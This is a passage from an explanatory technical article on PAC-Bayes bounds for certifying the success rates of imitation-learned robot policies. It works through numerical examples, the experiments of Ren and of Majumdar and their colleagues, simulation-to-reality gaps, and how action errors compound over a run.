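Take $N=500$, $\delta=1\%$, an empirical cost of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 5 nats. The numerator is then 13.4 nats: 5 for the distance from the prior, 4.6 for the confidence level and 3.8 for $\ln(2\sqrt N)$. The square-root form gives

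$$0.02 + \sqrt{\frac{13.4}{1000}} \approx 0.136.$$

The tighter form bounds the average failure rate by the largest $p$ that satisfies $\mathrm{kl}(0.02\,\|\,p) \le 13.4/500 = 0.0268$. Solving numerically gives $p \approx 0.071$, so the engineer can state with 99% confidence that policies drawn from this posterior fail at most 7.1% of the time on average, instead of 13.6%.

| KL from the prior, in nats | Square-root form | Binary KL form |
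|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.112 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 0.189 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.349 | 0.254 |

The difference arises because the observed failure rate varies much less from sample to sample when the true rate is near 2% than when it is near 50%, but Pinsker's inequality allows for as much variation in both cases. The binary form's advantage is largest when the sample contains no failures. With the same 5 nats, the square-root form then gives 0.116 and the binary form 0.026. Quadrupling the number of environments roughly halves the first figure, to 0.059, and reduces the second almost fourfold, to 0.007.

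Majumdar and colleagues train the posterior by minimising the square-root form, which is easier to optimise, then report the binary form. This is valid because the binary inequality holds for all posteriors at once, including one found by minimising a different objective.

For a neural network, nobody can compute the average over the posterior exactly, so Majumdar and colleagues draw $L$ policies, run each one in every sampled environment, and allow for sampling error with a second failure probability $\delta'$. If $L$ is 10,000 and $\delta'$ is 1%, a measured cost of 0.02 has to be raised to 0.025. This raises the certificate from 0.071 to 0.079 and lowers its confidence to 98%, and the engineer has to simulate five million runs.

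### From McAllester to Maurer

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds a year later. His first theorem covered only finite or countable sets, and his next covered general sets. Alquier's statement of the general version has $\tfrac52\ln N + 8$ where the modern square-root form has $\ln(2\sqrt N)$. That version would give 0.202 in the running example.

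Seeger and Langford then replaced the squared difference with the binary KL divergence. An early version of their theorem had $\ln(2N)$ in the numerator and $N-1$ in the denominator, which gives 0.079 in the example. Maurer's note changed these to $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ and $N$, which gives 0.071. He called the improvement "not spectacular", but noted that with 10,000 data points it gives the same bound with a failure probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100. He also showed that the expectation in the first step is of order $\sqrt N$, so removing $\sqrt N$ from the bound altogether would take a different kind of proof.

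Later work has mostly built on this result. According to Alquier, replacing the binary KL divergence with another convex function doesn't seem to give a smaller bound on average, apart from the logarithmic term. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) still starts from Maurer's theorem.

The bounds attracted much more interest after 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained useful ones for deep networks. Their upper bounds on the error rate were 16% to 22% on a standard set of handwritten digits, where the true rate was about 3%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later lowered the bound to 2.8%, for networks with a test error of about 2%.

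### Where Bayes' rule fits in

Catoni took a different route from the same starting point. Alquier's version of his bound replaces the square root with a straight line. For any $\lambda > 0$ chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$C(P) \le \hat C(P) + \frac{\lambda}{8N} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The best posterior for this bound has an explicit formula, called the Gibbs posterior:

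$$P(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{-\lambda \hat C(\pi)}.$$

The Gibbs posterior reduces a policy's prior weight exponentially as its measured loss rises, and $\lambda$ sets how fast. For the running example the best choice is $\lambda = 196$, which gives a certificate of 0.118. Each failure in the 500 runs then lowers a policy's log weight by 0.39 nats, so ten more failures reduce its weight relative to another policy's by a factor of 50. At $\lambda = 500$ the factor would be 22,000. An engineer who doesn't know the best $\lambda$ in advance can fix a list of values before the runs and choose from it afterwards, which adds the logarithm of the list's length to the bound's complexity term.

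This formula looks like Bayes' rule, and for one particular loss it is Bayes' rule. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, replace the cost with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened. The sum of the log losses is minus the log-likelihood. With $\lambda = N$,

$$e^{-N \times \text{average log loss}} = \text{likelihood},$$

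so the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Setting $\lambda = \eta N$ gives the tempered posterior that Grünwald and van Ommen used when the model was wrong.

Germain and colleagues also show that, at this posterior, $N$ times the average log loss plus the KL divergence equals the negative log marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the average likelihood of all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. A prior that predicts the data well therefore lowers the certificate, just as it shrinks the confidence sets built from a Bayesian posterior.

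A Bayesian can attach a frequentist guarantee to a posterior without believing the prior or the likelihood. The guarantee covers only future log loss, which for an imitated policy measures how well the posterior predicts the demonstrator's next action. It doesn't limit how many mugs the robot drops or ensure that the posterior's credible bounds have their stated coverage. Because log loss has no upper limit, Germain and colleagues first have to exclude any hypothesis whose log loss could leave a fixed range.

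Another problem with choosing $\lambda = N$ is that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the term $\lambda/8N$ stays at 1/8 however much data there is. (Germain and colleagues use a looser constant and get 1/2.) In the running example, this choice raises the certificate from 0.118 to 0.164.

A different formula does much better at the same temperature. Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) contains a bound that Germain and colleagues write, for a $\beta$ fixed in advance, as

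$$C(P) \le \frac{1 - \exp\!\big(-\beta\hat C(P) - \tfrac1N[\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0) + \ln\tfrac1\delta]\big)}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This bound's best posterior is again a Gibbs posterior, now with $\lambda = \beta N$. At $\beta = 1$ the bound is 0.061 in the running example, lower than Maurer's 0.071 because it has no $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ term. With unlimited data and an empirical cost of 0.02, the bound would approach 0.031. It therefore doesn't converge to the empirical cost, but the gap is small when that cost is small.

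### Which policy does the certificate cover?

The 0.071 certificate applies to a robot that draws a new policy from the posterior before each run. Ren and colleagues likewise state their guarantee for imitated policies as an expected success rate over randomly sampled policies. An average failure rate of 0.071 could mean that every policy fails 7.1% of the time, or that 7.1% of the policies always fail and the rest never do.

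Most engineers would rather install one policy and keep it. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient shouldn't get a different answer each time the program runs.

The theorem doesn't cover the obvious choice, the posterior mean, which is the policy whose weights are the averages of the posterior's weights. If a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, half of the posterior's policies might steer 30 degrees left and the other half 30 degrees right. All of them get past, but their average steers straight into the obstacle. Demonstrations can easily produce such a posterior, since some people go left around an obstacle and others go right.

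Alquier shows that averaging the outputs is safe when the loss is convex, because the loss of the average is then at most the average of the losses. This holds for squared error but not for collisions. Classifiers can also be combined by majority vote, which has an error rate at most twice the voters' average. That guarantee is hard to extend to a policy that acts many times in a run, because voting at every step could produce a path that none of the policies would have taken.

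Putting the whole posterior on one policy doesn't help either. With a continuous prior, any single policy has zero prior mass, so the KL divergence is infinite.

What does work is to draw one policy from the posterior, once, and keep it. Catoni and, separately, Blanchard and Fleuret introduced bounds for this case in 2007. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, give a version by Rivasplata and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw,

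$$C(\pi) \le \hat C(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln^+\frac{P(\pi)}{P_0(\pi)} + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\ln^+$ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero. The KL divergence has given way to the log-ratio of posterior to prior density at the policy drawn. The average of this log-ratio over draws is the KL divergence, so a typical draw gets about the same certificate as before. If the policy has an empirical cost of 0.02 and a log-ratio of 5, the bound is again 0.136, and the binary KL version gives 0.071. An unlucky draw with a log-ratio of 8 would get 0.148 from the square-root form.

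The single-draw bound applies only to the posterior that one algorithm, fixed beforehand, produces from the sample, as *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) explains. The engineer therefore loses the freedom to choose among all posteriors after seeing the data, and also can't keep drawing policies until one looks good. Drawing ten and keeping the best is allowed if $\delta$ is divided by ten, which adds 2.3 nats and raises the bound from 0.071 to 0.077. The same paper proves a version that replaces the log-ratio with a Rényi divergence, a generalization of KL that depends on the whole posterior, so the penalty no longer depends on which policy is drawn.

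### What about the worst environments?

The certificate limits average cost, which can be low even when a policy fails disastrously in rare situations. The car in the earlier example learned to drive through pedestrian crossings, and one in every hundred of its choices was at a crossing. Suppose each choice is an environment, with a cost of 1 for driving through a crossing and 0 for everything else. A sample of 500 would contain about five crossings, and the car would fail at all of them, for an empirical cost of 0.01. With a KL divergence of 5 nats, its certificate is 0.052, which is a correct bound on its average cost and lower than the 0.071 of the running example.

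One remedy is to bound the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. The value at risk that Brown and Niekum used is the quantile where this tail begins, so it doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond it are. When every run either succeeds or fails, CVaR is the failure rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1. For the car, it is 0.1 at $\alpha = 10\%$ and 1 at $\alpha = 1\%$.

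Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim P}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)\big] \le \hat c + \sqrt{\frac{27\,\hat c\,K}{5\alpha N}} + 2\varepsilon\,\hat c + \frac{27K}{5\alpha N}.$$

Here $\hat c$ is the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ of the sampled environments, $K$ is the KL divergence plus $\ln(\lceil\log_2(N/\alpha)\rceil/\delta)$, and $\varepsilon$ is a sampling error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{\alpha N}$. Outside the logarithm in $K$, the number of environments $N$ is always multiplied by $\alpha$, because only the sampled environments in that worst share give information about the tail.

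This makes the bound loose. With 500 environments, $\alpha = 10\%$, a KL divergence of 5 and 99% confidence, the last term alone is 1.39, so the bound is vacuous even if no policy failed in the sample. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound here. Losses are never negative, so the average over the worst tenth can't exceed ten times the overall average, and the ordinary certificate of 0.071 implies a CVaR of at most 0.71.

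The theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues becomes useful when runs have graded costs and there are many environments. If the average cost is 0.1 and the worst tenth averages 0.2, multiplying a bound on the average by ten gives at least 1. The CVaR bound gives about 0.55 with 5,000 environments and 0.28 with 50,000.

For the car, looking at crossings separately would be more practical. Atbir and colleagues sort the data into groups and bound the average cost under the worst reweighting of those groups, where $\alpha$ limits how far the weights can move from reference weights chosen by the engineer. They also prove the first single-draw bounds for risks of this kind. With equal reference weights on junctions and crossings and $\alpha = 1/2$, the worst reweighting puts all the weight on crossings, where this car's cost is 1. But someone has to choose the right groups in advance, and five crossings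 are too few to certify even a car that stopped at all of them.

### What does the 99% refer to?

The guarantee is frequentist, so at most 1% of repeated samples would produce a false certificate. The true rate is usually lower because Markov's inequality, which Maurer calls the loosest step in the proof, allows for the worst case.

This guarantee does not mean there is a 99% probability that the policy in hand has an expected cost below 0.071. Suppose a thousand teams each train a policy on their own sample, and every policy has a true expected cost of 0.1. Up to ten teams might obtain certificates below 0.1 by luck. If a regulator approves only policies with certificates below 0.1, every approved policy has a false certificate, even though the 99% guarantee holds for the procedure.

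Dividing $\delta$ by 1,000 corrects for this by making all thousand certificates hold together with 99% confidence. This adds only 6.9 nats to each, which raises a bound of 0.071 to 0.088. An engineer who compares a thousand posteriors on a single sample doesn't need the correction, because the theorem already covers every posterior on that sample.

The certificate also leaves out anything else the engineer knows. If the 500 sampled rooms happened to be unusually tidy, the engineer has good reason to expect a higher cost in future, but the certificate stays at 0.071. To turn that knowledge into a probability for this particular policy, the engineer needs a prior that expresses real beliefs about rooms and costs, and the reliability of that probability depends on those beliefs.

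## Which imitation-learned policies have been certified?

In 2020, Ren and colleagues certified imitated policies for three simulated robot tasks: grasping mugs, pushing boxes and driving around furniture. They used PAC-Bayes Control, which Majumdar and colleagues introduced in 2018 for policies learned without a demonstrator.

### A whole run as one data point

To reuse a bound meant for classifiers, Majumdar and colleagues match each part of a classification problem to a part of robot control:

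| Classification | Robot control |
|---|---|
| Input, such as a photograph | Environment, such as a mug or a room |
| Hypothesis, which maps an input to a label | Policy, which turns an environment into a trajectory |
| Label | Trajectory, meaning all the robot's states and actions in the run |
| Loss on one input | Cost of the whole run |

The PAC-Bayes proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of the hypothesis, so it applies to policies unchanged. The environment includes everything random about the run, such as the robot's starting position. If the motors or sensors are also noisy, the engineer can treat the noise as a random part of the policy. The noise has the same distribution under the prior and the posterior, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence.

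The engineer must be able to measure the cost of any policy in every sampled environment, which is possible with a simulator but not with recorded demonstrations. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that real hardware may also work for tasks like grasping, where failures aren't dangerous.

In their first example, a simulated ground robot had to steer between cylinders. They wrote 50 steering rules by hand and gave each the same prior weight, so the KL divergence could not exceed $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats. They certified a collision rate of at most 17.8% with 100 environments and 9.6% with 10,000. The true rate was between 8.3% and 8.8% for every sample size.

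Majumdar and colleagues also trained a neural network to grasp 2,000 different objects. They certified a success rate of 70.6%, and the policy grasped 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The prior was little more than a guess that the middle of an object is a good place to grab it. They suggested that a prior learned from a human expert might give better bounds.

### Turning demonstrations into a prior

Ren and colleagues took up that suggestion by training a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a demonstration into a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent variable. The decoder takes $z$ and the robot's current observation and outputs an action. Training pushes the decoder to reproduce the demonstrator's actions and pushes the values of $z$ towards a standard normal distribution.

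After training, Ren and colleagues freeze the decoder, so each value of $z$ defines a complete policy. The prior is a standard normal distribution over $z$, and policies drawn from it resemble the demonstrations. In the mug task, $z$ consists of ten numbers, and different values make the robot grasp different points along the rim.

The next stage needs a task cost and $N$ new simulated environments. The posterior is another normal distribution, with its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each number in $z$. The algorithm tries out random policies in the simulator and shifts the posterior towards those with low costs, while the KL term holds it close to the prior. For these distributions, the divergence is

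$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \tfrac12\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_i^2\big).$$

The decoder's weights don't appear in this sum because they are the same under the prior and the posterior. The means and standard deviations that Ren and colleagues report for 1,000 environments give a divergence of 3.7 nats for the mugs, 5.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the pushing task, and 7.7 for navigation. In Alquier's example of picking a single network with a million two-valued weights, the figure is 693,000 nats.

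### The certified success rates

Ren and colleagues took 60 to 90 minutes per task to collect the demonstrations. For the mugs, they specified five grasps in each of 60 environments. They recorded 300 demonstrations for pushing and 200 for navigation, all in simulation. The table compares the cloned policies with the tuned ones, and the certificates hold with 99% confidence.

| Task | New environments $N$ | Success before tuning | Certified after tuning | Success after tuning |
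|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Pushing, easy | 500 | 84.2% | 86.1% | 92.9% |
| Pushing, easy | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| Pushing, easy | 2,000 | 84.2% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| Pushing, hard | 500 | 74.9% | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| Pushing, hard | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| Pushing, hard | 2,000 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| Navigation | 500 | 65.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
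| Navigation | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

The certified mug policies failed in 1.6% of test environments, although the certificate allows 7.0%. Most of this gap comes from the small sample. If the posterior for 500 mugs was also about 3.7 nats from the prior, even a divergence of zero would have lowered the certificate only to about 6.0%. On the hard pushing task, going from 500 to 2,000 environments raised the certified success rate by 5.6 percentage points but hardly changed the policy's actual success rate.

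The certificates for the mug and navigation tasks bound the success rate, because the cost is 0 for success and 1 for failure. For pushing, the cost grows with the box's final distance from the target, so 88.8% means that the average cost is at most 0.112. A policy that always left the box slightly short of the target, at a cost of 0.1 per run, would satisfy this bound without ever succeeding.

The certificates apply only to the kind of environment in the sample. In the navigation task, every environment was the same simulated home with one table and one chair in random positions, so the certificate covers new furniture and layouts but not a new home. The mugs were rescaled versions of a much smaller set of shapes, so they may not be independent samples.

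### What did the demonstrations contribute?

The 500 data points behind the mug certificate are costs that Ren and colleagues measured in new environments, not demonstrations. The demonstrations determined which policies the decoder could produce and how likely each one was under the prior. Ren and colleagues allow the demonstrations to come from a different distribution of environments than the one the certificate covers.

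A careless demonstrator would probably have made the certificate worse, but not invalid. Even if the demonstrations came from the driver who turned left out of habit, driving through a crossing in the sampled environments would still count against a policy.

To get a certificate, the engineer has to define success. For the mugs, Ren and colleagues required the robot to lift the mug's centre of mass by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching the mug. Many engineers turn to imitation because they can't easily write such a rule. An engineer who has a rule and a simulator could also use reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. The tuning stage already works much like this, but it searches over only five or ten numbers, and the demonstrations give it a good starting point.

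Variety in the demonstrations helped too. Ren and colleagues repeated the navigation experiment with a prior that always steered the robot through the left gap. It did about as well as the more varied prior before tuning, but afterward its success rate was 70.6%, compared with 79.9% for the varied one, because some of the new environments had a blocked or very narrow left gap.

The certified policies are therefore not pure imitations. The theorem can also certify a purely cloned policy if the engineer leaves the posterior equal to the prior, which makes the KL divergence zero. The cloned mug policy failed in 16.7% of tests. If it had failed at the same rate in the 500 new environments, its certified success rate would have been about 74%. The tuned policy's certified success rate was 93.0%, and most of the improvement came from better grasping of mugs.

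### Does the certificate cover the real robot?

Ren and colleagues then ran the tuned policies on a real robot arm without further training. In three rounds with 25 real mugs, the arm succeeded 25, 25 and 24 times. They regard this as validating the bound. The pushing results were less clear. They had certified the easy task at 88.8% in simulation, but three rounds of 15 real trials gave success rates of 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3%. They had certified the hard task at 79.1%, and all three rounds gave 80.0%.

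Two of the three easy rounds had success rates below the certified 88.8%, but this is weak evidence against the policy. If every trial had an independent 88.8% chance of success, at least one of the three rounds would have a success rate of 80% or lower about 55% of the time. The rounds had 39 successes in 45 trials overall, which gives an exact binomial 90% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 94%, so the true rate could be well above or well below the certified figure.

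*CORE-RL* illustrates the best that 45 trials can certify, which is a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence if none of them fails. With six failures, the same method certifies only a failure rate below 22%. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, an engineer needs about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

The pushing trials were not fully independent either. Each round used the same 15 boxes, and their listed sizes and weights suggest they were ten objects, some turned on different sides. Three of the boxes weighed 226 to 382 grams, while the simulated boxes weighed 100 to 200 grams, so the real trials sampled a somewhat different distribution from the one the certificate was based on.

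Majumdar and colleagues got a similar result with a small drone. They certified a success rate of 88.6% using 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, and the drone completed 18 of 20 real flights. Those 20 flights alone show only that the success rate is at least 71.7%, with 95% confidence.

Even thousands of successful trials wouldn't make the simulator's certificate apply to the robot, because the theorem was applied to simulated costs and bounds only their average. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect images from the real depth camera and small differences in how the arm moved affected the pushing results. If these differences raised the average cost by at most 0.05, the limit for the easy task would rise from 0.112 to 0.162, but the engineer would need real trials to justify the 0.05.

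Measuring all the costs on hardware instead would take far too long. The mug certificate required five million simulated runs, which would take a real arm nine and a half years at one grasp a minute.

### Certificates since 2020

No PAC-Bayes certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to bound the task success of an imitated policy. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, cites five papers that apply PAC-Bayes bounds to robot policies, the latest from 2023. Robot learning has changed a lot since Ren and colleagues' experiments. Many imitated policies are now diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of actions. Others are robot foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tasks and then adapted to a particular one.

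PAC-Bayes research has continued, but with other targets. In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) train diffusion policies with a bound on denoising error rather than task success. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* covers policies learned through reinforcement learning. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) proves a different kind of bound on how well a cloned policy generalises to new tasks, but the bound includes a constant that depends on the demonstrations, the expert and the cloned policy.

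For robot foundation models, some researchers study calibration instead. A model is calibrated if, among the runs to which it assigns an 80% chance of success, about 80% succeed. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) found that models that turn images and everyday-language instructions into robot movements were miscalibrated, and they proposed two corrections. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance of success from a model's internal features and calibrates the estimate on runs with known outcomes. These estimates could help a robot decide when to ask for help. But a policy that fails half the time can be perfectly calibrated, and good calibration in past runs doesn't give a limit on the failure rate in future ones.

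*Certify, Then Select* (2026) checks individual actions while the robot is running. At each decision, a diffusion policy proposes $N$ actions, and the robot executes one that passes the check. Suppose that each proposal has a probability of at least $\beta$ of passing and keeping the robot within a chosen set of states. If the controller picks such an action whenever there is one, the probability that it runs out of acceptable proposals at some point in $\ell$ decisions is at most

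$$\ell\,(1-\beta)^N.$$

With 50 decisions and 32 proposals each, the bound on the probability of leaving the set is 4% if $\beta$ is 0.2, but exceeds 100% if $\beta$ is 0.1. The result therefore depends on a value of $\beta$ that holds in every state in the set. It also covers only staying within the set, not completing the task.

Researchers have obtained bounds on task success by testing finished policies. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a diffusion policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table during training. With other objects on the table, none of them red, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate at 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in only 4 of 50, and the bound fell to 3.5%. *Probabilistic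 Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* also bounds how often a finished policy will reach a chosen level of performance on new tasks. Its experiments use reinforcement learning, but the theorem makes no assumption about training, so it would cover an imitation-learned policy too.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, address the gap between simulation and reality directly. Majumdar is one of the authors. They run the policy on the real robot in $n$ environments, simulate the same $n$, and then simulate $N$ more. In its simplest form, their estimate of real performance is

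$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{simulated}_j \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{real}_i - \text{simulated}_i\big).$$

The second term corrects the simulator's average error, and the confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both terms. The interval is valid for any sample size and any level of simulator accuracy, provided the environments are drawn independently from the distribution of interest.

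The first test used a diffusion policy that had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The policy was given other objects, and each run was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The robot tried each of 60 real objects from five positions, for a total of 300 real runs. With these runs alone, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16.

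They also tested π0, a robot foundation model they had adapted with 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects. When the object could start in any of four positions, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20% on average. Without the hardest position, the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation didn't help.

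## Which loss must be bounded?

An engineer who has recorded demonstrations but no simulator can't measure a policy's task cost as Ren and colleagues did, but can measure its imitation error, which is how much its actions differ from the demonstrator's. PAC-Bayes can bound either quantity, since its proof works for any loss between 0 and 1, but only task cost measures how good the policy is. To turn a bound on imitation error into a bound on task cost, the engineer also needs a theorem about how errors build up when the policy runs on its own.

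| Loss | What it measures | Range | What links it to task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task cost | How badly a run went | 0 to 1 | Nothing more needed |
| Action disagreement | How often the policy picks a different action in the demonstrator's states | 0 to 1 | A limit on how errors build up |
| Log loss | How improbable the policy makes the demonstrator's actions | No upper limit | The same, with milder growth |
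| Squared action error | How far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's | No upper limit | Knowledge of how the robot responds to small errors |
| Denoising error | How badly a diffusion policy predicts the noise added to demonstrated actions | No upper limit | A link from denoising to actions, then one from actions to cost |

One advantage of imitation losses is that the engineer doesn't have to define success. The theorems that link these losses to task cost hold for a broad class of costs at once, which may well include the one the demonstrator had in mind. But the theorems limit only how much worse the policy is than the demonstrator, so a perfect copy of a demonstrator who fails half the time will also fail half the time.

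### From action errors to task cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of small action errors can grow with the square of the length of the run. Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and write $J$ for the expected total. The demonstrator $\pi^*$ always takes the same action in the same state, and the policy $\pi$ picks a different action in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

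$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The policy's run matches the demonstrator's until their first disagreement. A demonstration contains $T\varepsilon$ disagreements on average, so the chance of at least one is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and the loss over the rest of the run is at most $T$. Multiplying these two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

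With 100 steps, a certified error rate of 1% allows an extra cost of up to 100, which is the largest total cost possible. An error rate of 0.1% allows up to 10.

These figures are less pessimistic than they look, because mistakes can come early. A policy that always gets the first action wrong and the other 99 right has an error rate of only 1%, but it could lose all 100 steps. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, the informal argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) would apply: the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and every step from then on is lost. The expected loss would then be 37 steps for an error rate of 1% and 4.9 steps for 0.1%.

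The same factor of $T^2$ applies to a PAC-Bayes certificate. Suppose the engineer has 500 independent demonstrations of 100 steps, the policies drawn from the posterior reproduce every action, and the KL divergence is 5 nats. As in the earlier example with no failures, the certificate is 0.026 with 99% confidence. If it bounds the per-step error rate, the extra cost could be as high as 264, and the bound is vacuous.

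The engineer can get a much tighter limit on the extra cost by scoring whole demonstrations, with a loss of 1 if the policy would depart from the demonstration anywhere and 0 otherwise. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the extra cost is at most the largest possible total cost times the probability of such a departure. The certificate is still 0.026, but it now limits that probability directly, so the extra cost is at most 2.6. If the policies departed from 2% of the demonstrations, the certificate would be 0.071 and the extra cost at most 7.1.

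All of this assumes that runs are separate episodes. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption to giving a driver a new car after every crash.

### When the growth is milder

A demonstrator who is available during training can show the policy how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, which runs the current policy, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then measured on the states the learner itself reaches. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the task loss when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the total added loss over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=2$, 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 2, whereas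 the quadratic bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

Foster and colleagues found that recorded demonstrations can be enough for milder growth, if the engineer trains the policy with log loss. The log loss of one demonstration, $\ell$, adds up $-\ln$ of the probability that the policy gives to each of the demonstrator's actions. If the policy samples its own actions in the demonstrator's states, it reproduces all of them with probability $e^{-\ell}$. The probability of departing somewhere is therefore

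$$1 - e^{-\ell},$$

which, averaged over demonstrations, is the departure probability in the previous bound. Log loss thus takes the whole run into account. The policy that always gets the first action wrong has an error rate of 1% per step, but its log loss is infinite.

For a deterministic demonstrator and a finite list of $|\Pi|$ policies that includes the demonstrator's, they prove that the policy with the lowest log loss on $n$ demonstrations satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

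$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total cost. With a million policies, 99% confidence and $R=100$, the limit is 31 for 500 demonstrations and 3.1 for 5,000. The length of the run matters only through $R$ and the list of policies. If each step can cost up to 1, then $R=T$ and the growth is linear. If the whole run costs 1 for failure and 0 for success, the limit doesn't grow with $T$ at all. However, this assumes that one network chooses the actions at every step. With a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$, and costs charged at every step grow quadratically again.

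Their experiments mostly agree with this. With the reward kept on a fixed scale, regret did not grow significantly with the length of the run in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It rose with length in a task about closing brackets in the right order, probably because longer sequences need a more complex policy.

Human demonstrators don't always do the same thing in the same state. Foster and colleagues prove that the gap can then shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$ in general, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If costs build up at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do during training. Departures also become a poor measure of imitation. If a demonstrator goes left or right around an obstacle with equal probability, a perfect copy will depart from half of the demonstrations on average.

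The formula with $|\Pi|$ also brings back the realizability assumption, which PAC-Bayes was supposed to make unnecessary. If the demonstrator isn't in $\Pi$, the bound gains a term for the distance to the closest policy in $\Pi$, which the engineer doesn't know. A PAC-Bayes certificate on $1-e^{-\ell}$ avoids this problem because when no available policy resembles the demonstrator, the measured loss is high and so is the certificate.

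### When the growth is worse

The results so far suit a policy that chooses from a short list of actions. A robot arm or a car chooses positions or steering angles, and it will almost never match the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can estimate the function to within about $1/n$, but the estimate can still be slightly off at practically every new point. The disagreement loss, which counts any difference as an error, is then 1 however good the policy is, so engineers measure how far the policy's actions are from the expert's.

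Small distances can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a smooth, deterministic demonstrator in a system where the effects of any disturbance die away quickly, both with the demonstrator in control and with no control at all. The learner doesn't know the dynamics. It must return a smooth policy that looks only at the current state, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state. They construct a family of such problems in which the best achievable error on the demonstrator's states is of order $\varepsilon_n$, but for some member of the family the extra cost is at least

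$$C \min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; c\},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $T$ or $n$, and $c$ depends on how smooth the learner's policy has to be. The factor $1.05^T$ doubles about every 14 steps and reaches 131 after 100. In one version of the problem, $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Each additional 100 steps then requires about 17,000 times as many demonstrations to keep $1.05^T\varepsilon_n$ the same.

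The difficulty is that a good demonstrator never strays, so the demonstrations don't show how to come back. In a simplified version of their argument, a robot is off course by $x_t$, and its next error is

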